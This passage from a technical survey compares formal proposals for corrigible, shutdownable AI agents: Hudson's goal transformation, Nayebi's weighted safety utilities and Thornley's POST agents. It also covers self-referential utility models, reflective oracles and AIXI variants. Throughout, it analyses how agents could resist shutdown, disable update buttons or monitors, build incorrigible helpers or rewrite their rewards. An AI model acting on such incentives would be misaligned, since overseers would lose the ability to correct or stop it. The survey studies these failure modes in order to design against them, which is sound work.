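| Direct, refuse | 5.90 | 5.90 |
| Direct, accept | 2.95 | 6.90 |
| Detour, refuse | 3.87 | 3.87 |
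| Detour, accept | 3.87 | 4.87 |

The agent takes the direct path and shuts down if the tile triggers a request. Because the new goal has a discount factor of 0, the agent has no reason to care which goal it will have at the next step. It still pursues the target because Q already includes the long-term value of reaching it.

Some updates might also improve the agent's abilities, so that accepting them would serve even its original goal better than refusing. In those cases, Hudson suggests using the larger of the values with and without refusal.

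### What the theorem guarantees

The main result, Theorem 3.1, applies to every "basic" goal, meaning one whose rewards don't depend on which goal is stored in the state. A goal that rewarded the robot for keeping its present goal would not be basic, and the transformation would not remove that direct incentive.

The theorem states that the transformed version of any basic goal is corrigible. This holds because the reward always uses the value of refusing an update, so a guarantee that the goal would survive an accepted update changes none of the numbers, and the best actions stay the same.

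Under the theorem, the transformed goal also has an optimal policy that takes the same actions as an optimal policy for the original goal, and earns the same total as measured by the original goal, until the first request for an update. This part requires Condition 1, which resembles Holtman's C3. Under this condition, an action must have the same results whichever goal the agent has, except for whether the goal itself changes. People who treated the agent better because they knew it was corrigible would violate the condition. Hudson expects most violations of this kind to favour the corrigible agent.

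"No loss of performance" has a narrow meaning here. Suppose the cleaning robot can spend the morning cleaning, which is worth 3 by noon and 7 by the end of the day, or preparing, which is worth nothing by noon and 12 by the end of the day. The office manager will certainly switch it off at noon. A robot that planned to obey would clean. The transformed robot scores both plans as if it would refuse the order, so it compares 7 with 12 and prepares. It then shuts down at noon with nothing done. This isn't a loss under the theorem, because a robot with the original goal and the option to refuse would also have prepared.

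Hudson shows that no other corrigible goal does better by the original goal's standards if the goal is guaranteed to survive authorised updates. But that comparison also leaves out the benefit of preparing for an update.

### Interruptions and tampering

People may need to stop an action halfway through, for example if a robot arm is about to hit someone. Hudson calls a goal interruptible if it is corrigible and the possibility of such an override never changes which actions are best. Transformed goals meet this standard.

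Few other goals are interruptible. Hudson proves that if every action has a close alternative that makes an interruption more likely and otherwise changes little, an interruptible goal must reward the choice of an action in a given state, not the result. A goal that rewarded results would give the agent a reason to avoid or seek interruptions that change those results.

Hudson uses the same timing to deal with an agent that mistakenly learns in training to value the reward itself. The agent receives its reward after choosing an action but before carrying it out. If the action rewrites the reward function, the change comes too late to raise that reward, and with a discount factor of 0 the agent doesn't value later rewards. This works only if the agent has learned the one-step horizon. Hudson thinks it is reasonable to assume that such a horizon is the default and that training would have to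 instil long-term goals, but doesn't prove this.

### New agents and free ways to block updates

An agent might still build a helper that refuses updates. Hudson's extension lets the agent refuse updates on behalf of all the helpers it creates, so making them corrigible no longer threatens the original goal. The extension also subtracts a penalty whenever the agent creates a helper that is incorrigible or might create incorrigible helpers. This penalty is larger than any possible difference in value between actions.

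The proof assumes that designers have a list of all the actions that create such helpers. Hudson doesn't define the list, but suggests that in the short term it could cover any action that trains a neural network on an incorrigible goal. This wouldn't settle Holtman's case of the hobby club that builds petrol engines with the agent's money. The extension also measures performance by the goal with the penalty included, so it doesn't count what the agent loses by giving up a useful but incorrigible helper.

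Blocking updates can also have no downside for the agent. If the button in the grid were on the direct path, pressing it would take no extra steps, and the transformed agent would have no reason to press it or avoid it. Hudson therefore advises designers to make sure that disrupting an update channel always has a downside for the agent.

A small disincentive is not enough to prevent interference that brings a separate benefit. The cleaning robot that gains 0.2 by removing a dusty panel would still remove it, along with the button's wiring, because the gain counts whether or not the robot refuses updates. Hudson acknowledges that agents may block shutdown as an unintended side effect and suggests adding methods that encourage cautious actions.

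### Results in two gridworlds

Hudson tested the transformation on small neural networks. In one grid, the agent had to cross two tiles to reach a target worth 32. Each tile had a 90% chance of shutting the agent down and a button that disabled the tile. One tile represented an authorised channel, whose requests the agent could refuse, and the other represented an unauthorised channel. The intended behaviour was to disable the unauthorised tile and accept any request from the authorised one.

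Hudson compared five training methods, running each 64 times. Every agent first practised on 512 episodes of good routes and then trained on 1,024 more. The table gives results first for a grid with both tiles active, then for one with only the authorised tile active.

| Training method | Accepted an authorised shutdown | Disabled the authorised tile |
|---|---|---|
| Hudson's transformation | 89%, 92% | 3%, 0% |
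| Standard training | 6%, 8% | 11%, 0% |
| Reward of 2 for accepting | 6%, 8% | 11%, 0% |
| Reward of 128 for accepting | 9%, 9% | 11%, 0% |
| No option to refuse | 0%, 2% | 63%, 80% |

Because requests arrived only 90% of the time, the transformed agents accepted almost every one. When the authorised tile was inactive, they reached the target in every run. The agents that couldn't refuse usually disabled the tile instead, as the theory predicts.

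The refusals by agents with a reward of 128 are harder to explain, because these agents could earn four times as much by accepting shutdown as by reaching the target. They still refused in 75% of runs in one grid and 83% in the other. During practice, all the agents had taken only actions that refused shutdown, and these agents apparently didn't unlearn the habit. The comparison therefore measures how quickly each method learns as well as what it rewards.

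In the other grid, agents earned a reward of 1 for each fruit they picked, ripe or unripe. Some unripe fruit was supervised, and picking it had a 90% chance of sending an update that would make the agent pick only ripe fruit. Hudson varied the amount of fruit and trained 32 agents with each method.

The transformed agents had acceptance rates of 95% to 98%, compared with about 5% under standard training. Agents that couldn't refuse avoided supervision. Where fruit was plentiful, they picked an average of 5.2 unripe fruits but only 0.3 supervised ones. In the same setting, a reward of 64 for accepting worked nearly as well as the transformation, with an acceptance rate of 96%, but the rate fell to 74% where fruit was scarce. Agents trained with this reward also often passed up a ripe fruit next to them to look for a supervised one.

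In a separate test, describing the transformed goal in the prompt reduced the rate at which language models disabled a monitor from 73% to 1%.

The experiments also show a risk in the design. Designers have to give the agent an easy way to refuse updates, and the agent may use it if training doesn't instil the transformed goal. With both tiles active, the agents with standard training refused authorised shutdown in 78% of runs.

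### Ranking deference above the task

In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Nayebi (2025) proposes an objective that rewards deference directly. The paper uses a version of the off-switch game in which the assistant and the person may see different things and the assistant can send messages. The assistant can act at once and disable the switch, wait for approval, or turn itself off.

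Its score is a weighted sum of five utilities. The example weights below meet Nayebi's conditions if the task utility lies between −10 and 10 and the smallest nonzero impact penalty is 0.5.

| Utility | How it scores a choice | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Deference | +1 for waiting, −1 for acting at once or turning itself off | 73 |
| Switch access | Minus any change in the expected chance that the switch works | 43 |
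| Truthfulness | +1 if every message is true, otherwise −1 | 42 |
| Low impact | Minus the average change, from 0 to 1, in a set of side goals | 41 |
| Task | The ordinary usefulness of the result | 1 |

With these weights, the worst possible result of waiting is 73 − 42 − 41 − 10 = −20. The best possible result of acting at once is −73 + 42 + 10 = −21, even before any penalty for disabling the switch, so the assistant always waits.

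Theorem 1 generalises this. If the gaps between the weights are large enough, every optimal policy waits for approval, keeps the switch working, tells the truth and avoids counted side effects. Among the remaining options, it chooses the one with the highest task utility. The conclusion about waiting follows closely from rewarding waiting with the largest weight.

Nayebi also proves that an assistant can meet these conditions and still do harm. If a careless overseer approves every action and each is worth −2, a perfectly corrigible assistant carries them all out.

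The switch utility penalises any change in the chance that the switch works, even an improvement. If the cleaning robot tightened a loose wire and raised that chance from 50% to 100%, its switch score would fall by 0.5, although Soares and colleagues wanted a corrigible agent to make this kind of repair.

### Error bounds and longer games

Real assistants would have to learn these utilities from data. Theorem 2 limits the probability that the assistant acts without approval, turns itself off, lies or causes a counted side effect in a single round:

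probability of failure ≤ (planning error + 4 × scoring error) × (1/Δ₁ + 1/Δ₂ + 1/Δ₃).

The margins Δ₁, Δ₂ and Δ₃ measure how strongly the weights favour waiting, honesty and low impact, and in the example they are 1, 23 and 0.5. If both errors are at most 0.01, the limit is 0.05 × 3.04, or about 15%. Larger margins reduce the limit.

Theorem 3 extends the bound to T rounds, but it becomes much weaker. The formula includes the factor

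1 + 1/γ + 1/γ² + … + 1/γᵀ⁻¹,

which allows for the fact that a failure in a late round has little effect on the discounted total. Tětek and colleagues found the same kind of growth for agents that modify themselves. With γ = 0.05, the factor for five rounds is about 168,000.

A discount factor that low may be hard to avoid. The theorem requires each margin to be larger than 2Mγ/(1 − γ), where M is the largest possible score in one round. Nayebi says suitable weights exist for γ below one third in the most favourable case. But the low-impact margin can't exceed the low-impact weight, and the three weights ranked above it are larger, so M must be more than four times that weight. The condition can then hold only if γ is below one ninth.

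For higher values of γ, Nayebi recommends clipping the rewards. Clipping the rewards in every round to the same range wouldn't be enough when γ is one half or more, because no margin can be wider than that range, and the bound on later rounds would be at least as wide as the range.

The longer game also includes a meter that runs from 0 (full human control) to 1 (no human control). If no failure of the listed kinds occurs, the chance that the meter ever exceeds λ is at most exp(−λ²/2T). For λ = 0.5 and T = 100 rounds, this bound is 99.9%, which is almost no protection.

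### Limits on checking an agent

Nayebi would hard-wire the five utilities and copy them into every agent that the assistant creates. They are external utility functions that nothing can rewrite in the setting of the main theorems. This matters because Nayebi also proves that no single reward function can make an agent corrigible in every environment of a class where one available action permanently replaces all rewards with a higher constant. The weighted sum is a single number, so it would be vulnerable to the same action if the environment could replace it.

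Outsiders might still change a real assistant's utilities. Nayebi proves that no program can decide, for every possible agent and environment, whether the agent will ever violate corrigibility. Such a checker could solve the halting problem, the undecidable question of whether a given program ever stops. One could run the checker on an agent that executes the given program and violates corrigibility if and only if that program stops.

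Checking an agent's safety over a limited number of steps is easier. Nayebi describes a test that runs simulations and adds random noise to protect private data. Nayebi defines a safe agent as one with no chance of a violation within the chosen number of steps, but the test in the proof passes any agent whose estimated violation rate is below 25%. With enough samples, an agent that misbehaved in 10% of runs would probably pass.

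Nayebi also lists several practical problems. Measures of honesty and impact work for chats of about 4,000 tokens, but agents that use tools for hours need better data. Designers still have to set the weights by hand, and the impact measure doesn't yet cover continuous or very large sets of actions.

### No preference about when shutdown happens

In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, Thornley (2025) proposes removing a preference that leads agents to resist shutdown, rather than rewarding them for deference. POST stands for "Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories". A trajectory is a possible history, and its length is the time before shutdown. The agent may prefer one eight-hour history to another, but it has no preference between any eight-hour history and any four-hour one.

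A POST agent lacks a preference between histories of different lengths, which is different from being indifferent between them. Someone who is indifferent between two jobs will take whichever one adds a small bonus, while someone who can't rank them may still have no preference after the bonus. Similarly, slightly improving one of the histories doesn't give a POST agent a preference between them.

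An agent with no preference between two options chooses at random, but Thornley argues that this would not lead a POST agent to resist shutdown some of the time. A competent agent never considers any length of history impossible, so it gives every length some probability whether it resists shutdown or allows it. It can therefore compare the two options length by length.

Thornley illustrates the next step with an ice-cream shop where a wheel picks your flavour. If you have no preference among the flavours, you won't pay the shop to make one of them more likely. Thornley calls the equivalent attitude to shutdown Neutrality, meaning that the agent never gives up anything to shift probability between histories of different lengths.

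In Thornley's main example, an agent that cares only about paperclips can allow shutdown or spend one paperclip's worth of effort resisting it.

| | Paperclips if shutdown comes early | Paperclips if shutdown comes late | Chance of late shutdown | Expected paperclips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allow | 1 | 3 | 10% | 1.2 |
| Resist | 0 | 2 | 90% | 1.8 |

An ordinary maximiser resists shutdown because resisting gives a higher expected number of paperclips. The neutral agent compares the two options separately for each length, and it allows shutdown because doing so yields one more paperclip than resisting at every length.

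Neutrality doesn't rank two options when one is better for short histories and the other for long ones. Thornley therefore derives a stronger rule, Neutrality+, from further conditions on the agent's preferences. Under this rule, the agent adds its expected utilities for each length and ignores how likely each length is. It can still invest, because earning nothing now and 3 later gives 0 in the short history and 3 in the long one, a sum of 3. Earning 1 now and nothing later gives 1 in each history, a sum of 2.

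Researchers have begun to train agents this way. According to *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), Carissa Cullen and colleagues trained agents to collect coins in gridworlds where the agents could press buttons to delay the end of the game. The reward function encouraged the agents to vary how long their games lasted. The researchers scored each agent on how evenly it chose between game lengths and on how many coins it collected at each length.

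### When a neutral agent resists

The argument applies only when resisting shutdown hinders the agent's pursuit of its goal. Thornley expects this to be true almost always, because effort used to resist can't be used for the goal. An agent could still block shutdown by accident, for instance by building a factory on top of the only stop button because the site is the most convenient. Thornley recommends having several separate ways to shut the agent down.

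An agent might also learn about its own power from surviving. Suppose it resists shutdown, survives, and takes its survival as evidence that it is powerful enough to make 10 paperclips later. Resisting then gives 0 + 10 = 10, while allowing shutdown gives 1 + 3 = 4, so an agent that follows Neutrality+ resists. Thornley answers that surviving after very little resistance would be even stronger evidence of power. The agent would therefore resist so feebly that it would rarely succeed.

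The proposal also has a version of the flaw that Soares and colleagues found with the coin and the mechanical arm. Suppose an agent will soon learn whether it can earn an extra 3. It can now build a robot that will protect it from shutdown only if the news is good. Building the robot raises the agent's average earnings in long histories from 2.5 to 3.33 and leaves them at 2 in short ones, so the agent builds it. If the robot costs 1 at the start, the averages fall to 2.33 and 1, and the agent doesn't build it. Thornley relies on such costs, and on the agent choosing the cheapest way to protect itself from shutdown, which people are likely to notice.

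Neutral agents can be reckless for the same reason that they don't resist shutdown. In another of Thornley's examples, honest work earns $1 now and theft earns $2. Either way, the agent earns another $100 if it keeps running, but theft makes early shutdown 99% likely, while work makes it only 1% likely. Work has an expected value of about $100 and theft about $3. The neutral agent steals because theft earns a dollar more whether or not the agent is shut down early. Thornley answers that people can shut the agent down and retrain it to dislike stealing.

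### Hudson's criticism of Thornley

Hudson objects that Thornley's approach can reduce performance and doesn't ensure corrigibility, because an agent with even a very small chance of surviving a shutdown command acts as if survival were certain.

The cleaning robot's choice between cleaning and preparing shows the problem. If the robot has a 99.9% chance of stopping at noon, cleaning has an expected value of about 3 and preparing about 0.01. But an agent that follows Neutrality+ ignores these probabilities and values cleaning at 3 + 7 = 10 and preparing at 0 + 12 = 12, so it prepares.

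Thornley gives a partial answer, though not in reply to Hudson. Designers can train the agent to give some run lengths less weight. If full days counted half as much, cleaning would score 6.5 and preparing 6, so the robot would clean. But it would also clean on a day when it was almost certain to run until evening, because the weights don't change with new information about how long it will run.

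The criticism of performance applies to Hudson's own agent, because it too prepares for the afternoon and would do so even if shutdown at noon were certain.

Thornley criticises Armstrong's and Holtman's agents for planning as if nobody will shut them down, and for having no incentive to preserve their ability to respond to a shutdown command. The first criticism is right, but the second doesn't fit Holtman's car factory, where the agent gives up cars to protect the reward function it will use after someone presses the stop button. A neutral agent gives some weight to short histories, so designers can give it a reason to respond well when the command arrives. It still wouldn't spend resources to repair a broken stop button if the only effect were to make early shutdown more likely.

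### What the agent has to represent

The proposals require different kinds of knowledge, and they reduce performance in different situations:

| | Hudson | Nayebi | Thornley |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place of the goal | In the world state | Outside the world | Outside the world |
| What the agent must estimate | The value of each action if it refused updates | The state of its switch, the truth of its messages and its side effects | The utility of each action for every possible time of shutdown |
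| Main loss of performance | It prepares for a future that an update may cancel | It waits for approval, and gives up task value to avoid counted side effects | It ignores changes in the likely time of shutdown, including those it causes |
| Treatment of new agents | A penalty for creating incorrigible ones, which needs a list | It copies its own utilities into them | It will probably copy itself, which preserves neutrality |

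Nayebi's approach can reduce performance the most. In the example with five weights, the smallest counted side effect lowers the score by 0.5 × 41 = 20.5, while the best and worst task results differ by only 20. The cleaning robot would therefore accept the worst task result instead of the best to avoid that side effect.

Hudson's agent needs the most unusual estimate, because it must keep predicting what would happen if it refused updates while it learns to accept them. Hudson suggests that during training, choosing to accept updates should result in acceptance only with some probability, which decreases as training goes on, so that the agent still experiences refusal. When no update arrives, accepting and refusing have the same results, so the agent can learn about both from either one.

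A neutral agent doesn't need to represent its own preferences, but it may have a reason to change them. Thornley acknowledges that the agent's choices violate independence, a standard axiom of rational choice, and that someone could exploit this by offering it a series of trades that leaves it worse off. The agent might alter its preferences to avoid such losses, and might then resist shutdown. Thornley expects such a change to be difficult, resource-intensive and easy to notice, but the proposal has no formal model of an agent rewriting its preferences.

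Only Hudson's model includes updates that install an entirely new goal while the agent is running. To give a neutral agent a different goal, people would shut it down and retrain it.

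## What a model that contains its own utility function requires

Holtman and Hudson both divide the state of the world into a stored goal and everything else. A goal is a rule for scoring states, and in these models the states themselves contain goals. The model is therefore inconsistent unless the modeller limits which goals can appear in a state.

### More functions than states

Suppose the office is either clean or dirty, and a utility function gives each state a score of 0 or 1. There are 2² = 4 such functions. If the robot's chip can hold any of them, a state consists of the office's condition and the stored function, which makes 2 × 4 = 8 states. There are 2⁸ = 256 functions that score these eight states. If the chip can hold any of those, there are 2 × 256 = 512 states and 2⁵¹² functions, a number with 155 digits.

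With m conditions and n storable functions, there are mn states and 2ᵐⁿ functions over them. A chip that could hold every function would need n = 2ᵐⁿ, which is impossible because 2ⁿ is always greater than n.

The chip can't hold every possible utility function, even if it can hold infinitely many. For any set of functions that the chip can hold, we can define a new function, g, that gives each state the opposite of the score given by the function stored in that state. If the chip could hold g, then in a state where g is stored, g would have to give the opposite of its own score. That is a contradiction, so g can't be in the set. Although g would be a perverse goal for a robot, a set of all functions would have to include it.

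Everitt and colleagues ran into the same problem with policies in 2016. In their model, an action includes the choice of the next policy, so a policy takes histories that refer to policies and returns actions that also refer to policies. If the agent could choose any policy, the set of policies would have to be larger than itself.

### Names, layers and functions that ignore the goal

Their solution is to let the agent choose from a set of names. An interpreter, written ι, turns each name into a policy. The names could be finite strings of 0s and 1s, for example, with ι running each string as a program. There are then far fewer names than policies, so most policies have no name and the agent can't select them.

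This need not matter, because Everitt and colleagues prove that one can always add a name for the best policy. They start with the best rule for choosing world actions, such as chess moves, and define p* as the name of the policy that follows this rule and chooses p* again at every step. The policy can refer to itself without paradox because it contains only its own name. Since neither the world nor the utility function responds to which policy the agent installs, no series of modifications can do better. But the theorem adds the name by definition, without showing that any program computes the policy, let alone one that fits on a chip.

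For utility functions, the remedy is simpler. The functions in the 2016 model are modification-independent, meaning that they don't depend on which function the agent has installed. In the office, this leaves the four functions that depend only on whether the rooms are clean. The chip can hold all four, and the set never grows. Hudson's "basic" goals don't depend on the stored goal either. The drawback is that the robot can't have a goal about its goals, such as Omohundro's function that rewards time during which the stored function is zero.

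Hudson's full model does allow goals about goals, and an appendix sketches two ways to keep them consistent. In the first, a reward function takes as input the physical object that stores a goal, or the parameters of some broad formula, instead of the goal itself. For example, a formula with ten one-bit parameters can specify at most 1,024 functions. Combining the 1,024 parameter settings with two office conditions gives 2,048 states, so the formula covers only a tiny fraction of the 2²⁰⁴⁸ two-valued functions over those states.

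Hudson also assumes that the set includes the transformed version of every goal in it. The basic transformation adds only one new goal for each original goal, because applying it twice with the same bonus has the same effect as applying it once. The extension that penalises building incorrigible helpers subtracts a further penalty each time it is applied, so it produces an endless series of new goals that no finite set of parameter settings can represent.

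The second method arranges functions in layers. Functions in layer 0 read only the environment. Those in layer 1 can also read the stored goal, but only after a "grounding function" has replaced it with a layer-0 function, so no function ever has itself as an input. Ignoring actions and discount factors, the office has four layer-0 functions. A layer-1 function then has 2 × 4 = 8 possible inputs, so there are 256 such functions. Modellers can add any finite number of further layers. However, no function in the model can distinguish two layer-1 goals with the same grounding, so a robot could want to keep some goal with a given grounding but couldn't want to keep one exact layer-1 goal.

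In Holtman's 2019 model, a state can store any member of "the set of all possible reward functions". Those functions score whole states, including the stored function, so the definition, read literally, needs a similar repair. The main proof would still hold, because it concerns only three functions, and condition C2 already requires each of them to give the same scores whichever of the three the agent stores. Holtman's simulator can't have used the full set, since it handles only universes with finitely many states. But the penalty of 10,000 for changing the stored function depends on what that function was before and after a step. A reward function that ignores the stored function can't include this penalty, so this part of the design needs names or layers.

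### Best actions that depend on one another

The definition is still circular even when the set of goals is restricted. Suppose the cleaning robot is deciding whether to let a technician install the plant-watering goal. To evaluate this option, it has to predict what a watering robot would do. The watering robot may later have to decide whether to let the technician restore the cleaning goal, so it has to predict what the cleaning robot would do.

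If there is a last day, one can work backwards from it. On that day, a robot with either goal takes the best action according to its own utility function. On the day before, either robot can work out what both would do on the last day, and so on back to the start. This method also works for Holtman's corrected agent, whose function R refers to the values that agents storing R_N and R_S would expect. At each time step, one calculates the values for R_S first, then R_N, then R.

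The model also needs a rule for breaking ties. Suppose a cleaning robot can keep its goal and clean two rooms tomorrow, which is the last day, or accept a watering goal. With the watering goal, it could start at either end of the building and would score both routes equally, but one route leaves three rooms clean and the other leaves none. Accepting the watering goal is therefore worth either 3 or 0 by the cleaning robot's current utility function, and keeping its goal is worth 2, so the better choice depends on how the tie is broken.

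Holtman's general definition doesn't specify how the agent breaks ties. The simulator assumes the agent takes whichever tied action has the lowest value under the function doing the evaluation, so the cleaning robot would refuse. The agent in the proof prefers actions that leave its function unchanged. If a tie remains, it can follow a fixed order, such as shortest command first.

### When there is no last day

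An endless future has no final time step from which to work backward. Everitt and colleagues prove that an optimal policy still exists in their model, given a constant discount factor. But their model avoids the circularity because only the agent can change its utility function, and it can always choose to keep it. It is therefore optimal for the agent to follow the best rule for world actions and never change the function. The proof doesn't cover a world in which a technician or a timer can replace the utility function.

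Hudson's model does include such changes. In game-theoretic terms, each goal is a player that moves whenever the robot has that goal stored. The model defines optimal behaviour as an equilibrium, in which the policy for each goal is best given the policies for all the others. Hudson does not prove that an equilibrium exists or that there is only one.

To see what can go wrong, suppose a timer switches the robot between cleaning and watering every night. On any day, the robot can lock itself in a cupboard for good. The discount factor is 0.9 per day, and the two goals score the possibilities as follows:

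| What the robot does | Score by the cleaning goal | Score by the watering goal |
|---|---|---|
| Locks itself away on a cleaning day | −1 | 2 |
| Locks itself away on a watering day | −2 | 1 |
| Never locks itself away | 0 | 0 |

No pair of fixed rules is stable for the two robots. If the watering robot would lock itself away tomorrow, the cleaning robot expects 0.9 × (−2) = −1.8 from carrying on, so it should lock itself away today for −1. But if the cleaning robot always does that, the watering robot should carry on, because 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 is more than 1. If the watering robot always carries on, the cleaning robot should carry on too and get 0. And if the cleaning robot always carries on, the watering robot should lock itself away for 1.

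The two goals can reach an equilibrium if the robot chooses at random, as Hudson's policies allow, and locks itself away with a probability of about 19% each day. Game theorists have known since the 1960s that a discounted game with finitely many players, states and actions has an equilibrium of this kind. Hudson's set of possible goals is infinite, so the result applies only if the modeller restricts the goals to a finite list.

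Holtman's agents don't choose at random, but each state in that model records everything that led up to it, so their choices can depend on the day. In the example, an eight-day cycle works, in which the robot would lock itself away on one particular cleaning day or on the watering day after it, and carry on during the other six. More generally, if only finitely many things can happen at each step, one can end the game after some number of steps, solve it backwards, and then keep moving the end further away. Because discounting makes the distant future matter less, at least one plan remains an equilibrium in the limit.

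There may be more than one solution, even without ties. Suppose each goal scores −1 if the robot locks itself away on that goal's own day, −2 if it does so on the other goal's day, and 0 if it never does. Neither robot has a reason to change if both always carry on. The same is true if both would lock themselves away at the first chance, because waiting a day would lower the score from −1 to −1.8. In a game with a last day, the only solution is for both to carry on.

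A modeller who refers to "the optimal policy" for such a world therefore has to say which equilibrium they mean. The choice can affect Hudson's transformed goal, whose rewards depend on what the agent could expect in the long run under the original goal. If only authorised updates can change the goal, the agent can remove the dependence on other goals by refusing those updates. If accidents can change it too, the rewards may differ between equilibria.

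### Predicting oneself

The agents in these examples already know how their world works. An agent that has to learn this needs hypotheses that include itself. AIXI has none, because it considers only environments that a program can generate, and no program can carry out AIXI's own calculations. Wyeth and Hutter describe this as an "unrealizable" problem. Something outside AIXI's hypotheses helps to produce the history it learns from, so it is hard to guarantee that AIXI will learn to predict that history.

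A more powerful predictor is not enough, because a program could query the predictor about its own next action and then do the opposite. *Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) avoids this paradox by using probabilities. Its oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions about programs that can flip coins and consult the same oracle. Each question is whether a given program M outputs 1 with a probability greater than a given number p. The oracle must answer yes if the probability is greater than p and no if it is less, but it can answer at random if the probability is exactly p.

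Suppose a program asks an oracle whether the program will output 1 with probability greater than one half, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. Any fixed answer would be wrong. If the oracle instead answers yes at random half the time, the program outputs 1 with probability exactly one half, and in that case the oracle is allowed to answer randomly. *Reflective Oracles* proves that some oracle satisfies these rules for all such programs at once.

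If AIXI and the environments it considers can all consult such an oracle, the agent is no longer too complex to appear in its own hypotheses. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues use this in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) to construct a class of strategies for players who have to predict one another. The class contains every computable strategy and the best strategies for players who are uncertain which members of the class they face. The strategies are "limit-computable", meaning a program can produce estimates that eventually settle on the right answer, but it cannot compute how close its current estimate is.

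Wyeth and colleagues also prove that infinite computable games have equilibria that players with a reflective oracle can compute. Their players are separate agents, but one could treat a finite list of stored goals as the players and define the game so that a goal's moves have no effect unless the robot is currently storing it. An equilibrium would then exist among successive goals. But it would be a Nash equilibrium, which doesn't require sensible behaviour after events that never happen in equilibrium. The equilibrium could therefore include an absurd policy for a goal that the robot never adopts, and the robot might avoid adopting the goal because of that policy.

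Wyeth and Hutter consider the reflective version of AIXI an excellent and perhaps underappreciated approach. Its main limitation is that it still assumes unlimited computing power. An agent that can already calculate anything has no use for faster hardware, so it is unclear how reflective AIXI would treat self-improvement.

### Learning about one's own policy

Elliot Catt and colleagues introduced another variant, Self-AIXI, in 2023. It is uncertain about its own future behaviour as well as its environment. It learns to predict its policy from its past actions, and it plans only one step ahead. Suppose the cleaning robot can clean one room today or recharge so that it can clean two tomorrow. With a discount factor of 0.9, recharging is worth 1.8 rooms if the robot is sure it will clean both tomorrow. If it predicts from its past actions only a 50% chance that it will, recharging is worth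 0.9 rooms, so it cleans one room today.

An agent like this could keep rejecting good plans because it has never carried one out. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) says that Catt and colleagues relied on unjustified assumptions when they tried to prove that Self-AIXI eventually acts optimally. It proposes a version that takes a random action with a small probability ε, and proves that this version's performance eventually comes close to the best possible. Self-AIXI also needs a set of possible policies that includes an optimal one. Wyeth and colleagues use reflective oracles to construct such a set, which gives the agent consistent beliefs about its own policy.

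Self-AIXI assumes that its policy and its environment are independent. Wyeth and Hutter study a more general agent, "joint AIXI", whose hypotheses are programs that generate the whole history, including the agent's actions. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (2007) suggested exploring this option. A hypothesis gains weight when it predicts the agent's actions well, so the agent treats its own choices as evidence about the world.

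For example, suppose the robot considers two hypotheses equally likely. Under the first, it cleans 90% of the time and the office manager is pleased 80% of the time. Under the second, it cleans 10% of the time and the manager is pleased 20% of the time. Neither hypothesis includes any effect of cleaning on the manager. An agent that treats its actions as inputs would expect a 50% chance of a pleased manager whatever it did. Joint AIXI would treat cleaning as evidence, which would raise the probability of the first hypothesis to 90%. It would therefore expect a 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 74% chance of a pleased manager after cleaning and 26% after staying idle. It would clean because cleaning is evidence that the manager will be pleased. Philosophers call this way of choosing evidential decision theory.

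Wyeth and Hutter prove that joint AIXI's model can fail to learn a very simple environment, which returns each action, 0 or 1, as the next percept. For some sequences of actions, the probability the model assigns to the whole series of correct percepts falls towards zero. In ordinary AIXI's model, this probability always stays above some positive number.

The probabilities that joint AIXI gives to the possible next symbols can add up to less than 1, because some programs stop producing output. Rescaling them to add up to 1 ensures that the model learns to predict any deterministic environment in its class, whatever the agent does. Wyeth and Hutter doubt that this holds for environments with random events, but the question is open.

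The negative result assumes that an adversary picks the actions, and the harmful sequences must be ones that no program can generate. A real joint AIXI agent would pick its own actions and might never produce such a sequence. Nobody knows whether the agent would learn to behave well in reasonable environments.

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* also describes agents that predict their actions and percepts together, and uses reflective oracles to ensure that the true universe is among their hypotheses. The agents initially give more weight to simpler universes. Since a universe with two similar agents is shorter to describe than one with two unrelated agents, each agent expects from the start that others may resemble it.

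This can change how the agents behave towards one another. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players might each get 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and the other player gets 0. Suppose an agent believes the other player will make the same choice with probability q. It then expects 3q from cooperating and q + 5(1 − q) = 5 − 4q from defecting, so it cooperates if q is above 5/7, or about 71%. The paper proves that such agents eventually come close to a "subjective embedded equilibrium", in which each agent's policy is best given its beliefs, including its beliefs about how its choices correlate with others' choices. The paper sets self-modification aside, so these agents never have to predict how they would act with a different goal.

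### Learning to predict one's own values

*Self-Modeling Agents and Reward Generator Corruption* (Hibbard, 2015) starts with a robot deciding whether to buy more memory. The robot can't use its present memory to calculate everything it could calculate with more. Hibbard's agent instead learns from experience how its actions affect the value it achieves.

At each step, the agent calculates a value for each past action by adding up the discounted utilities since that action and scaling up the total as if the same sequence repeated forever. If the utilities were 1, 0 and 1 and the discount factor is 0.9, the total is 1.81, which scales up to 1.81/(1 − 0.9³), or about 6.7 out of a possible 10. The agent adds these values to its record as though they were observations, so its world model has to learn to predict them. It then takes the action with the highest predicted value.

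The agent looks no further ahead than its next action, so it doesn't have to assume anything about what form it will take later. If earlier upgrades led to higher values, its model can predict that another one will too. Hibbard compares this with chess programs, whose search depth and playing strength are related closely enough to predict an improved program's strength before building it. Hibbard sees no circularity in this self-model, because an agent with limited history and resources learns only an approximate model of itself. The number of steps is finite and the model's programs can't run forever, so the agent is computable, although it would need enormous resources.

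The utility function in these equations is external. If the robot kept it in rewritable memory and used whatever was there to calculate past values, a model that represented the calculation could predict that rewriting the function would produce higher values. The robot would then have the same reason as a hedonistic agent to switch to "always 1".

Hibbard also returns to the danger that an agent might change people to make them easier to satisfy. Judging every option by people's values at one fixed time would remove that incentive. But the agent might then delete the part of its design that updates this time as people's values develop. Hibbard therefore scores each past action by the values people held just before it. An action gets 0 if it made people rate the same events more highly, for instance if they rated a week 7 afterwards that they would have rated 4 before. The agent may still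 take harmful actions of a new kind if its model fails to generalise from past cases. Hibbard finds it hard to imagine a proof that this won't happen, but thinks it may be possible to estimate the probability that it will.

### Which part of the machine is the goal

The formal models assume that it is clear which part of the state is the utility function and what it means. On a real chip, the function is a pattern of bits, which have meaning only because another part of the robot reads them in a certain way. In Everitt and colleagues' model, an interpreter ι does this reading and nothing can damage it, but a robot's interpreter is itself hardware and software that can be damaged.

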